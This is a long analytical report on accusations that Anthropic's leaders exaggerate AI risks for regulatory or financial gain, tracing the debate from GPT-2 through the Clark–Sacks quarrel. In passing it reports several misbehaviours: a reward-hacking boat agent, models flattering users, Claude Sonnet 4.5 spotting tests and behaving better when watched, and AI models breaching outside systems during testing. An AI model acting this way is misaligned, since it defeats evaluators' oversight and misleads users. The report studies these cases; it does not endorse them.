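# The charge that Anthropic's leaders hype AI or spread fear for gain

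## What the charge says and where it came from

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for its Claude models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had led research at OpenAI. Jack Clark, another founder, is a former technology journalist who had led OpenAI's policy work, and he has done much of Anthropic's talking to governments and the public.

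The two men make broadly the same forecast. They expect AI to surpass leading human experts within a few years. Amodei calls this "powerful AI", meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on their own. Both men expect great benefits, especially in medicine, and grave dangers, including AI that helps people build weapons, sudden job losses, and systems that their makers fail to control.

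Since 2023, and much more loudly since October 2025, critics have replied that these forecasts are overblown and that Anthropic gains from them. The critics include Trump administration officials, rival executives, and accelerationists, who want AI built quickly and with few restrictions. They also include researchers such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, who doubt that current methods lead where Amodei and Clark think they do. Some critics say the forecasts help Anthropic raise money, because investors will pay more for a company whose product might remake the world. Others say the forecasts encourage rules that only rich companies can meet, which would hold back smaller competitors and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

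### Four claims in one accusation

People who make the charge often treat four claims as one: that the leaders' forecasts are false, that the forecasts go beyond the evidence, that the leaders don't believe them, and that the leaders profit from them. Any one of these can be true while the other three are not.

The charge combines four claims, each of which can be true without the others: that a warning is false, that it is exaggerated, that the speaker doesn't believe it, and that the speaker gains from it. For example, a woman who sells flood barriers might warn a town that the river will flood within ten years. She may profit from the warning even if she believes it, has read the gauges correctly and turns out to be right. A retired engineer with nothing to sell could sincerely give the same warning with the full support of the river records, and it would still be false if no flood came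 in those ten years. If the records supported only an even chance of a flood and he sincerely said it was certain, he would have exaggerated even if the flood came. A clerk who reads out the official warning because it is his turn may privately think the river is harmless, even though the forecast is sound.

The barrier seller's financial accounts contain no information about the river, but they do affect how far the town should rely on her word. When nobody else can read the gauges, her interest is a good reason to discount what she says and look for a second opinion. It hardly matters if the readings are public, because the town can check for itself. Anthropic's case falls between the two. Outsiders can test the models it releases and check forecasts once their dates have passed, but they depend a good deal on the company's word about unreleased systems and internal measurements.

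In this report, hype means a claim about AI that goes beyond the evidence and benefits the speaker, so a profitable forecast that the evidence supports isn't hype. Fear-mongering means deliberately raising more alarm than the evidence supports in order to get something. A sincere person can therefore be guilty of hype but not of fear-mongering.

Money can influence what people believe without anyone lying, and that possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely than others to found companies that build it, and they then spend their days among colleagues and investors who expect it too. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* made an early form of the charge in 2023 about Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had both warned of an AI catastrophe.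 It said a cynic might notice that such warnings kept their names in the press and improved their image as futurists, but it allowed that the two men might actually believe what they were saying.

### The GPT-2 dispute of 2019

Amodei and Clark were caught up in a dispute about hype before Anthropic existed. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a short opening, it could often write a page or more of coherent prose. Both men signed the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI published only a much smaller version of the model, out of concern that people would use the full one to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and gave fake news articles, impersonation and phishing as examples.

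Much of the academic field was unimpressed. Jeremy Howard, of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, summed up two complaints from researchers the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). They thought the model was nothing special, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to win press coverage by making it sound too dangerous to share. Howard rejected the first complaint. He agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model from months before, with no real algorithmic leap. But he said every layperson he had talked to was stunned by it, and he argued that the hard part in the history of technology is often showing that a thing can be done at all.

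On the second complaint, he tried to estimate what secrecy would achieve. He guessed that another group could retrain the model in a month on 80 rented graphics processors for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error, so secrecy would give the world a couple of months to prepare. Meanwhile, anyone with roughly $100,000 could have the technology, including a foreign power that wanted to disrupt an election, but the small organisations that might build defences could not. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. His worry about small organisations resembles the later argument that caution favours the rich, although he was writing about withholding a model, not about law.

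The announcement only partly fits the hype charge. It listed the model's failures, such as passages about fires burning under water, and reported a success rate of about half on topics that were common in the training data. It called the decision an experiment, admitted uncertainty about whether it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. A team that cared only about publicity would probably have left most of this out. On the other hand, the post ended by advertising jobs, and refusing to release a model is more newsworthy than releasing one.

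Other people did take the reasoning seriously. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the ground that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that Hugging Face, a company that shares AI models, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of GROVER, a similar model. These decisions are decent evidence that the concern was more than a stunt, though the other groups may have been imitating OpenAI. In May 2019 OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and shared larger ones with selected partners. It published the full model that November.

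Howard did not mention legislation when he summarized the complaints. OpenAI had asked governments to consider monitoring AI's effects more systematically, a modest request and not an obvious way to hurt a rival. The later accusation that AI companies want rules because rules would protect them draws on an older argument from economics.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to benefit the public end up serving the firms they regulate, often by keeping out competitors. The idea is usually traced to a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler proposed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works mainly to the industry's benefit. Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate to protect the public.

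Stigler starts from the government's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can seek four things from that power: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that weaken substitute products, and fixed prices. Industries often prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He argues that voters put up with such arrangements because each of them loses too little to study the matter, while the industry has a great deal at stake.

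For evidence, Stigler looked at the weight limits that every American state placed on trucks in the early 1930s. He tested whether the number of trucks on farms, the quality of the roads, and the average length of a railway haul predicted how strict the limits were. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, and the limits were tighter where railway hauls were short, as one would expect if the railways had influenced them. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

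But a government acting for the public might have produced the same pattern. In a later assessment, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese report the objection that thinly populated states would have both longer railway hauls and less to fear from heavy trucks. They add that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, that businesses often fight regulation and lose, and that the deregulation of airlines and trucking a few years later was hard to reconcile with his theory. He also assumed, without showing it, that private and public interests conflict, though a rule can serve both.

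The economist Sam Peltzman, who turned Stigler's idea into a formal model, developed that last point. Drug regulators require proof that a medicine is safe and effective. This may well be good for patients, but the cost of the proof falls much harder on a small innovator than on an established company. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives this example along with the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, whose compliance costs drove many small banks out of business. There is a similar worry about AI. By July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all asking for regulation, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that these companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process would demand, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. On Peltzman's view, a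 rule could favour the large companies in this way and also make people safer. Stigler also recognised that regulation can favour smaller firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and Andreessen

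Stigler's theory explains why a company might want a rule, but it is less help in explaining why the public would go along. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, offered an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. When he joined a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected companies to hate the costly ones, but he met industry representatives who were afraid he would get rid of those rules.

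Yandle explained it with the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down the legal competition for a day. The two groups need not like each other or even talk. Their combined support gets the law passed and makes it hard to repeal, and the regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. The explanation holds whether or not the Baptists are right about alcohol. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle described the idea as "perhaps novel but crude".

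Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought the idea of Baptists and bootleggers into the argument about AI in June 2023 with *Why AI Will Save the World*, a long essay against what he considered a moral panic. His Baptists were the people who truly believe that AI threatens humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open source. The passage names no company. When he repeated the argument on a podcast a month later, a spokesperson for his firm declined to say which "big companies" he meant, according to Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*.

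Andreessen changed Yandle's story in ways that matter for Anthropic. In Yandle's version both parties gain, since the Baptists do get their quiet Sunday. In Andreessen's the bootleggers win and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong, even if they were right about the danger, because the profit-seekers have used them as cover. His evidence was Dodd-Frank. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks came out much larger. Because his claim is about outcomes, a campaigner can be honest and correct and still do harm.

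He also said that one person could be both Baptist and bootlegger. Anyone who takes a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic", he wrote, is probably a bootlegger. This test is very broad. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, objected that one of the links it gave as an example of such paid attacks led to a Stanford research project that had described AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Taken strictly, the test would also cover Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies and who sat on the board of Meta.

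Andreessen had a different explanation for believers who build AI themselves, and it comes closest to what critics now say about Amodei. He quoted John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. On this reading, a warning about one's own product is a boast. Andreessen advised watching what such people do and ignoring what they say. That is reasonable advice, but following it could also favor a company that acts on its warnings to its own disadvantage.

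Andreessen conceded that identifying the actors and impugning their motives is not enough, and that one has to consider the arguments on their merits. On the merits, he argued that AI is code with no goals of its own, so the idea of it deciding to kill people is a category error, and that believers in the danger offer no testable hypothesis. The strength of those points doesn't depend on whether anyone profits from AI.

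### LeCun names Amodei

By autumn 2023 the complaint was common among investors. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley credited Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington, as Mollman reported in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (2023). Some people who wanted regulation shared the worry. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had been calling for an international AI research body since 2017, wrote in Communications of the ACM that he was "really, really worried" about rules that would entrench existing companies and do little for humanity.

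Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, later made the charge against specific people. On 29 October 2023, while arguing on X with Max Tegmark, a physicist who had campaigned for a pause in AI development, he wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. DailyAI reproduced the post.

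LeCun treated the academics differently. He told Tegmark that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the last two fellow pioneers of the field, were "giving ammunition" to the people lobbying for a ban on open research. Andreessen also described sincere campaigners as cover, but LeCun did not insult their sincerity. In the longer text preserved in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, LeCun added that very few of their academic colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios. This appeal to expert opinion would count against the forecasts whatever the executives' motives were.

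His main concern was that, if the campaign succeeded, regulation would kill open-source AI and leave a handful of companies on the American West Coast and in China in control of the systems through which people get their information. He called that outcome a catastrophe. According to Tech Newsday, he also complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as data theft and the exploitation of workers.

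The much-quoted passages mention no particular bill, so readers in 2023 could not have checked the accusation against a bill's text. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake. It gave away the weights of its Llama models, and rules against open models would have hurt it more than they hurt Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. That stake doesn't make LeCun wrong, and he had long favoured open research. But Andreessen and LeCun, who did the most to popularise the charge in 2023, both had ties to Meta, the large company with the most to lose from the rules they opposed.

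LeCun made the accusation again two years later, this time against Anthropic in particular, after the company reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* covers the exchange. By then White House officials were making the charge too.

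## Jack Clark's "appropriate fear" speech and the quarrel it started

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) in his newsletter, Import AI. It was the text of a speech he had given at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, California. The White House joined the argument the next day. People on both sides have quoted a few phrases from the speech, some of which read rather differently in context.

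### The creature in the dark

Clark begins by recalling that as a child he feared that shapes in his dark bedroom were creatures, but when he turned on the light he saw a pile of clothes, a bookshelf or a lampshade. With AI, he says, the world has turned on the light and found real creatures. He calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and says that anyone who refuses to believe in it is guaranteed to lose. He also questions other people's motives, as Sacks would later question his, saying that some are spending tremendous amounts of money to persuade the public that AI is only a tool. He doesn't name them, but Silicon Valley firms had by then put more than $100 million into new political committees that promote AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*.

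Clark calls himself a "technology optimist", by which he means someone who thinks that people can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), that it will be confusing and powerful, and that it might arrive soon. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He uses "pessimist" for someone who thinks AGI is impossible, so an optimist in his sense can still be terrified.

Clark says he came to the view reluctantly, after a decade of watching computers do startling things once researchers gave them more computing power. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Later AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player after practising for the equivalent of thousands of years. Clark then saw the first GPT models from inside OpenAI. He used to call Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say he was worried that Amodei kept being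 right. He now sees no technical obstacles ahead.

Clark is arguing from past gains from scale, which are reasonable evidence about future ones, but he doesn't discuss what might interrupt them. He also points to the tens of billions of dollars that leading AI companies spent on training infrastructure in 2025, and the hundreds of billions he expected them to spend the next year. This spending is good evidence that the companies believe the forecast, but much weaker evidence that the forecast is right.

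Clark explains his fear with an example from a blog post that he and Amodei published at OpenAI in December 2016. They had trained a program to get a high score in a boat-racing video game, assuming that it would also win races. The program learned to ignore the finish line and drive to the middle of the course, where it ran over a barrel worth a lot of points, turned hard, bounced off some walls, caught fire and came back for the barrel, over and over. Amodei said he loved the boat because it explained the safety problem.

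Clark claims there is no difference between that boat and a language model whose training rewards something that only roughly tracks being helpful. The mechanism is similar, and the same issue of his newsletter describes some evidence for it. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon gave 11 leading models accounts of personal conflicts, including cases where human readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In those cases, the models' answers said the writer was not at fault 51 per cent of the time on average. People also rated the flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, so a company that trains a model on its users' ratings will tend to make it more flattering. But taking a user's side too often is a much milder failure than the boat's, which went in circles while on fire.

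### What Claude Sonnet 4.5 did

The most alarming lines in the speech concern Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released at the end of September. The model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, described a jump in "situational awareness", which Fortune (2025) defined as an ability to perceive one's environment and predict what will happen in it. The model often recognized that it was being tested. When an automated tester tried to get it to agree blindly with political opinions, it replied, "I think you're testing me", and asked for honesty about what was going on.

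The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, two outside organisations, also found more situational awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Anthropic reported that the model tended to behave unusually well when it recognised a test.

Safety tests are less informative when a model can tell it is being tested. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) considered whether this test-awareness might explain most of the model's improved safety results. He thought it probably didn't, because the model also improved in situations where it had too little context to tell a test from ordinary use. But he thought test-awareness had affected the results in many places, including some where Anthropic hadn't raised the issue.

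Clark goes much further. He says the tool sometimes seems to act as though it knows it is a tool, then that the pile of clothes on the chair is beginning to move, and then that he is sure it is coming to life. The test results don't support the last step. A model trained on enormous amounts of text could recognise a test without being alive in any sense, and the evaluators themselves called this test "somewhat clumsy".

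Clark seems to have seen the difficulty. People at the conference asked him whether his argument depended on AI systems being truly self-aware or sentient, and he answers in a preamble to the published text that this is "not load-bearing at all". Situational awareness frightens him because it is a symptom of something complicated inside the system that nobody can fully explain or predict. His policy ideas would be the same even if the cause turned out to be some odd kind of play-acting. This position is much easier to defend than his image of the moving clothes, which is what people remember.

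His remaining reason for fear is that AI has begun to help build AI. He is careful at first, saying that the industry has not yet reached self-improving AI and that AI now improves "bits of the next AI" with increasing autonomy. A couple of years earlier, he says, AI only sped up programmers a little, and a couple of years before that it was useless for building AI.

He then says that an increasingly self-aware system will "surely eventually" start thinking for itself about how it might want its makers to design it. Almost immediately afterward, he says that no system does this today and that he can't rule it out for the future. His evidence supports only this second, much weaker claim. The stronger claim also depends on self-awareness, despite his preamble.

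The speech offers imagery but few claims that anyone could later check. Clark gives no date for AGI and no probability of disaster, and he never mentions extinction. Axios' *New AI battle* summarised him as arguing that too many people pretend AI cannot threaten humanity. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* (2025) then put part of that summary in quotation marks, as if Clark had written it, so some readers saw blunter wording than he had used.

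### "Air cover"

Clark's requests are modest compared with his fears. He wants people in the industry to spend a bit less time promoting their own theories about self-improving AI and bioweapons, and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He says a relative, a schoolteacher, dreamed of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car and screaming at it to no effect. He guesses that many people now have similar dreams.

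He then urges the public to make demands of companies like his. People anxious about jobs, he says, should force the companies to share economic data. Those anxious about mental health and child safety should force them to monitor their platforms for harm and share what they find. Those worried about misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people intended, should force them to publish details. Clark does not ask for licences, a pause or limits on open-weight models. He also does not ask for subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, or any of the other favours that Stigler thought industries wanted from government.

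Critics can make more of a sentence shortly before these requests. Clark says that AI is becoming a subject for the public as well as for elites, that public conversations make far more drastic policies possible, and that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". In the next paragraph he says that the best hope is to tell far more people what the industry is worried about, and soon afterwards that there will surely be some crisis. Together, these remarks sound like a plan to frighten the public, wait for a disaster and then pass laws that would otherwise fail.

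Clark doesn't put them together that way. His remark about air cover describes how politics works, and he never says he would welcome a crisis. When he returns to the subject, he says governments and companies should have policies and a habit of openness in place before a crisis comes, which would be odd advice if he wanted to panic them into acting. But he clearly does want more ambitious policy, and he expects public alarm to make it possible. He never says what that policy would be, so people who already distrust Anthropic can supply their own answer.

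The speech also briefly promotes an Anthropic product. Clark says "And the proof keeps coming," then describes how good Sonnet 4.5 is at coding. Andreessen was criticising this kind of claim when he quoted von Neumann on confessing guilt to claim credit. But a marketing department would probably have cut much of the rest, including a friend's manic episodes and an imaginary hammer that comes off the production line and says it is a hammer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, thought nobody would publish something that sounded so "batshit to normies" unless he believed it. Mowshowitz included the remark among several defences in *AI #138 Part 2*. It is a good argument that Clark was sincere, but he still exaggerated in a couple of places.

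### Sacks's two claims

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, shared Clark's post on X on 14 October and wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He added that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Bloomberg reported both remarks that afternoon (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

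Sacks's accusation of a regulatory capture strategy repeats Andreessen's 2023 argument, except that Sacks named a company and left out the "Baptists", Andreessen's term for people who sincerely believe AI needs new restrictions. Calling something a strategy based on fear-mongering implies that it is deliberate, and Sacks offered no evidence of that apart from the speech itself.

His claim about state laws is easier to check, and it doesn't hold up well. Gizmodo found little to suggest that Anthropic caused states' AI laws. The company had backed SB 53, a new California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. But Gizmodo says Anthropic opposed a stronger California bill the year before, while Mowshowitz says the company got that bill weakened and then declined to endorse it. Neither account fits a company stirring up a rush of state laws.

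Mowshowitz, who accused Sacks of lying, is hardly neutral, but some of his points are specific. He could remember only one state bill that Anthropic had endorsed outright, SB 53, and he wrote that Sacks himself had praised it a week earlier as a possible model for a national law.

The best support for Sacks is that Anthropic had lobbied against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have ended the supposed frenzy immediately. Gizmodo, citing Politico, also reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple what it spent the quarter before. However, OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025.

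### Clark's answer and Krishnan's argument

Clark answered on X in a friendly tone. He wrote that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, many of them new companies built on its models. Working with start-ups, he said, had taught Anthropic that simple rules would help everyone, provided small firms were exempt. He described SB 53 as lightweight and said he would prefer a federal standard. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft, and said that sensible rules now would make AI less likely to be regulated late and too restrictively, as nuclear power was.

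Clark told Bloomberg that he found Sacks's attack "perplexing" because Anthropic and the administration agreed on so much, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. eWeek reports that Clark also asked whether Sacks had published any approach to the federal regulation Sacks said was needed.

None of this answers the accusation of fear-mongering. Clark's shift from talking about creatures to talking about labels could suggest that the fear was for show, since labels seem an inadequate response to something that is coming to life. But people who stir up fear to get something usually ask for a lot, and Clark was asking for disclosure. Mowshowitz, who shares the fear, complains that Anthropic has mostly disappointed people who want AI bills passed.

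The next day, a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), described Sacks's post as the latest sign of a frustration that had been building for months. Sacks flatly denied that the government was targeting the company. He said that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and that Anthropic had set out to look like "a foe of the Trump administration". By then the argument had moved away from whether Clark's fears were justified.

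Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI and former partner at Andreessen's firm, revived the charge, beginning in much the same style as Sacks. He wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was allied with the left, angry about its lost influence, and trying to "sneak in" laws for the whole country through California (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

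But he also asked some better questions, mostly about safety organisations in general. How many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 per cent? Why does so much of the money for forecasts of AI progress come from one philanthropic circle, which includes Open Philanthropy? How often do the forecasters talk to people who use AI at home and at work, or to sceptical academics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor? He imagined someone in 1997 studying Google's search algorithm, deciding that it would help people make bioweapons, and stopping it.

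These questions would matter even if everyone involved were honest. Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed with much of the post, but he granted that parts of the AI safety world had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom. He also agreed that its forecasts had not always drawn on a wide enough set of experts, and that safety groups had lobbied successfully, especially under the previous administration.

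Mowshowitz replied that Open Philanthropy funds critics too, and had given Narayanan $863,143 for work on measuring AI's research abilities. He also pointed out that almost nobody had raised such alarms about search engines, whereas many people worried about AI long before it worked. He was less comfortable on the subject of outside forecasters. Researchers had asked "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, and their estimates of AI risk were much lower than his. He thinks those estimates are nonsense, but he admitted that the superforecasters' disagreement with him has to carry some weight.

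### The money on both sides

Journalists soon noted that both sides had interests at stake. Axios asked whether Sacks could fairly accuse anyone of regulatory capture when he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests. It also asked whether Anthropic could fairly express "appropriate fear" while raising and spending billions to advance the technology. Axios thought the company's stance might help it recruit researchers who care about safety but would win it little favor in Trump's Washington. Amodei had also publicly supported Kamala Harris for president.

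Gizmodo looked more closely at Sacks's investments. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, said they had sold large parts of their AI and crypto holdings. But in July, Craft had led a $22 million funding round for a start-up that makes AI tools for federal contractors, and the start-up mentioned in its press release that the White House's AI adviser had co-founded Craft.

Many critics of the industry partly agreed with Sacks. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* called Clark's essay "self-serving sci-fi speculation" and noted that many critics think such talk makes AI companies look more valuable and helps them shape the rules. It added that the argument would be far more compelling from someone other than Sacks or Elon Musk, who had influenced AI policy by working directly for the president. That is a fair complaint about Sacks and Musk, but it has no bearing on whether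 they were right about Anthropic.

On 17 October, Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that, after years of weighing "corporate BS", he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He thought the two sides held different philosophies about the technology. In his account, Sacks sees steady improvement and healthy competition, with none of the predicted catastrophes, while Clark, who works close to the researchers, thinks it is too early to relax because AI may learn to improve itself. Albergotti himself expected AI to keep making basic mistakes and to need human supervision at most tasks for the foreseeable future.

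Albergotti's opinion is more useful than most because he doesn't share Clark's forecast and had no obvious reason to flatter him. An employee of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, who posts as Roon also said that Anthropic's leaders were obviously sincere. But sincerity answers only part of the charge. Albergotti also quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were genuinely worried but called the company hypocritical for building AI anyway.

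Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic on 20 October. He called it "one of the good guys", along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticised unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", which most people took to mean Musk's xAI. He disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. His post did not discuss forecasts or state laws, and neither did Sacks's first reply, which called him the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Musk added, "Indeed." Sacks then said the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulations through Democratic states such as California.

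### Amodei's statement of 21 October

The next day Anthropic published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Amodei mentions neither Sacks nor Clark's speech. He refers only to "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company's policy positions and says he wants to correct them.

He opens by agreeing with Vice President JD Vance that the country should maximise AI's helpful uses, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimise the harmful ones. He then says that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, and that the company will not build some products even if they would make money. The revenue figure was an odd thing to cite so early, since the critics' main charge was that Anthropic profited from its warnings.

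Amodei then answers Sacks's description of the company as a foe with a long passage on its cooperation with the government. He lists a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and the use of Claude on classified networks. He says Anthropic praised Trump's AI Action Plan, joined White House efforts on healthcare and education, and has hired Republicans as well as Democrats.

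Amodei says that Anthropic disagreed with "a single proposed amendment" in the president's budget bill, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, because it would have blocked state action without putting any federal rule in its place. The Senate had rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, so it is hard to treat one AI company as the reason the states remained free to legislate. Amodei repeats that he would prefer a national standard, and says that Anthropic backed SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

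On start-ups, he replies that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He adds that damaging start-ups would make no sense because they are among the company's most important customers.

The exemption is the stronger point. Anthropic gains when small companies build products on Claude, but a start-up that trains its own models is a competitor, and rules could hurt competitors without affecting customers. Amodei also says nothing about open-weight models, although LeCun's main worry in 2023 was what would happen to them.

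He answers the argument that state regulation would give China the lead by saying that selling American chips for Chinese data centres is the greater danger. He says that Anthropic gave up significant short-term revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies.

The last topic is political bias, which Amodei seems to address because of Sacks's remark about "Woke AI". He cites a January study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model less biased than most competitors' models. He also cites a Stanford study from May, in which users rated many other companies' models as more biased than Anthropic's. The January study tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model. For the newest models, he relies on Anthropic's own system cards. He concedes that no company's model is perfectly balanced in every reply.

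Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) treated Amodei's statement as damage control and noted that Anthropic had not changed any of its positions. 404 Media thought he wanted to calm investors. Either aim would explain why he avoided the part of the charge that started the quarrel. He promised to speak honestly about risks and benefits, but he didn't defend Clark's fear or the forecasts behind it, and he gave no evidence that the company's warnings were proportionate to the danger. His statement therefore gave readers almost no help in judging whether Clark's speech or Sacks's post was closer to the truth about AI.

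Sacks was not persuaded. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026, after leaving his White House job, he was still describing Amodei's strategy as "regulatory capture" on the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts.

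## The case that the warnings are a bid for regulatory advantage

Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy in October 2025 but did not lay out the reasoning. Other critics have, and their combined argument is that warnings of catastrophe lead governments to regulate AI, which brings costs that a company must pay whatever its size, such as auditors, security staff and lawyers. Large companies can bear these costs most easily, and companies that keep their models closed can meet safety rules most easily. Anthropic is large and its models are closed, so the critics conclude that it profits from public alarm.

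Each of these steps is a factual claim that evidence could support or undermine. None of them depends on what Amodei or Clark believes, so testimony that they are sincere doesn't weaken the argument. For the same reason, the argument can't show that the warnings are a *bid* for advantage. That requires a further factual claim, that the leaders give the warnings because of what they stand to gain.

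The conclusion also depends on Anthropic coming out ahead, which critics rarely try to estimate. Anthropic would have to pay for auditors too, and alarm about AI is partly alarm about Anthropic. The company comes out ahead only if the rules hurt its rivals by more than the rules and the alarm together hurt Anthropic.

### From alarm to rules

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced that he was leaving the AI industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and wrote that AI could kill all humans. Within days lawmakers called for new rules, including some who seldom take a strong line on AI, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Most were Democrats, but the Republican senator Ted Cruz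 said he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks".

Much of this regulation was already under way, though it looks like a result of alarm. Six House members from both parties had proposed independent security audits in July. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the same month that he had been working on legislation "for quite a while". California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the day after Coxon's announcement, so the legislature must have passed it earlier. Lawmakers also had incidents to react to as well as speeches, because AI models from several developers had got into outside systems during testing. Alarm probably speeds up regulation, but incidents like these would frighten people even if Amodei kept quiet.

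Some critics suspect that Coxon's warning was less spontaneous than it looked. A public relations firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, was seeking an interview for him by 9 September, although he told the television presenter Bret Baier that he had not worked with any third parties. RedState's *Anthropic Keeps Selling AI Catastrophe. Its $8 Billion Loss Deserves More Attention* (2026), a hostile commentary, emphasizes the firm's involvement but concedes that the reporting doesn't show that Anthropic hired it. Hiring the firm would have been odd for Anthropic, since Coxon's complaint was partly about the company. ChinaTechNews' *Politicians to Humanity* (2026) describes an "intense backlash" against Anthropic in the days that followed.

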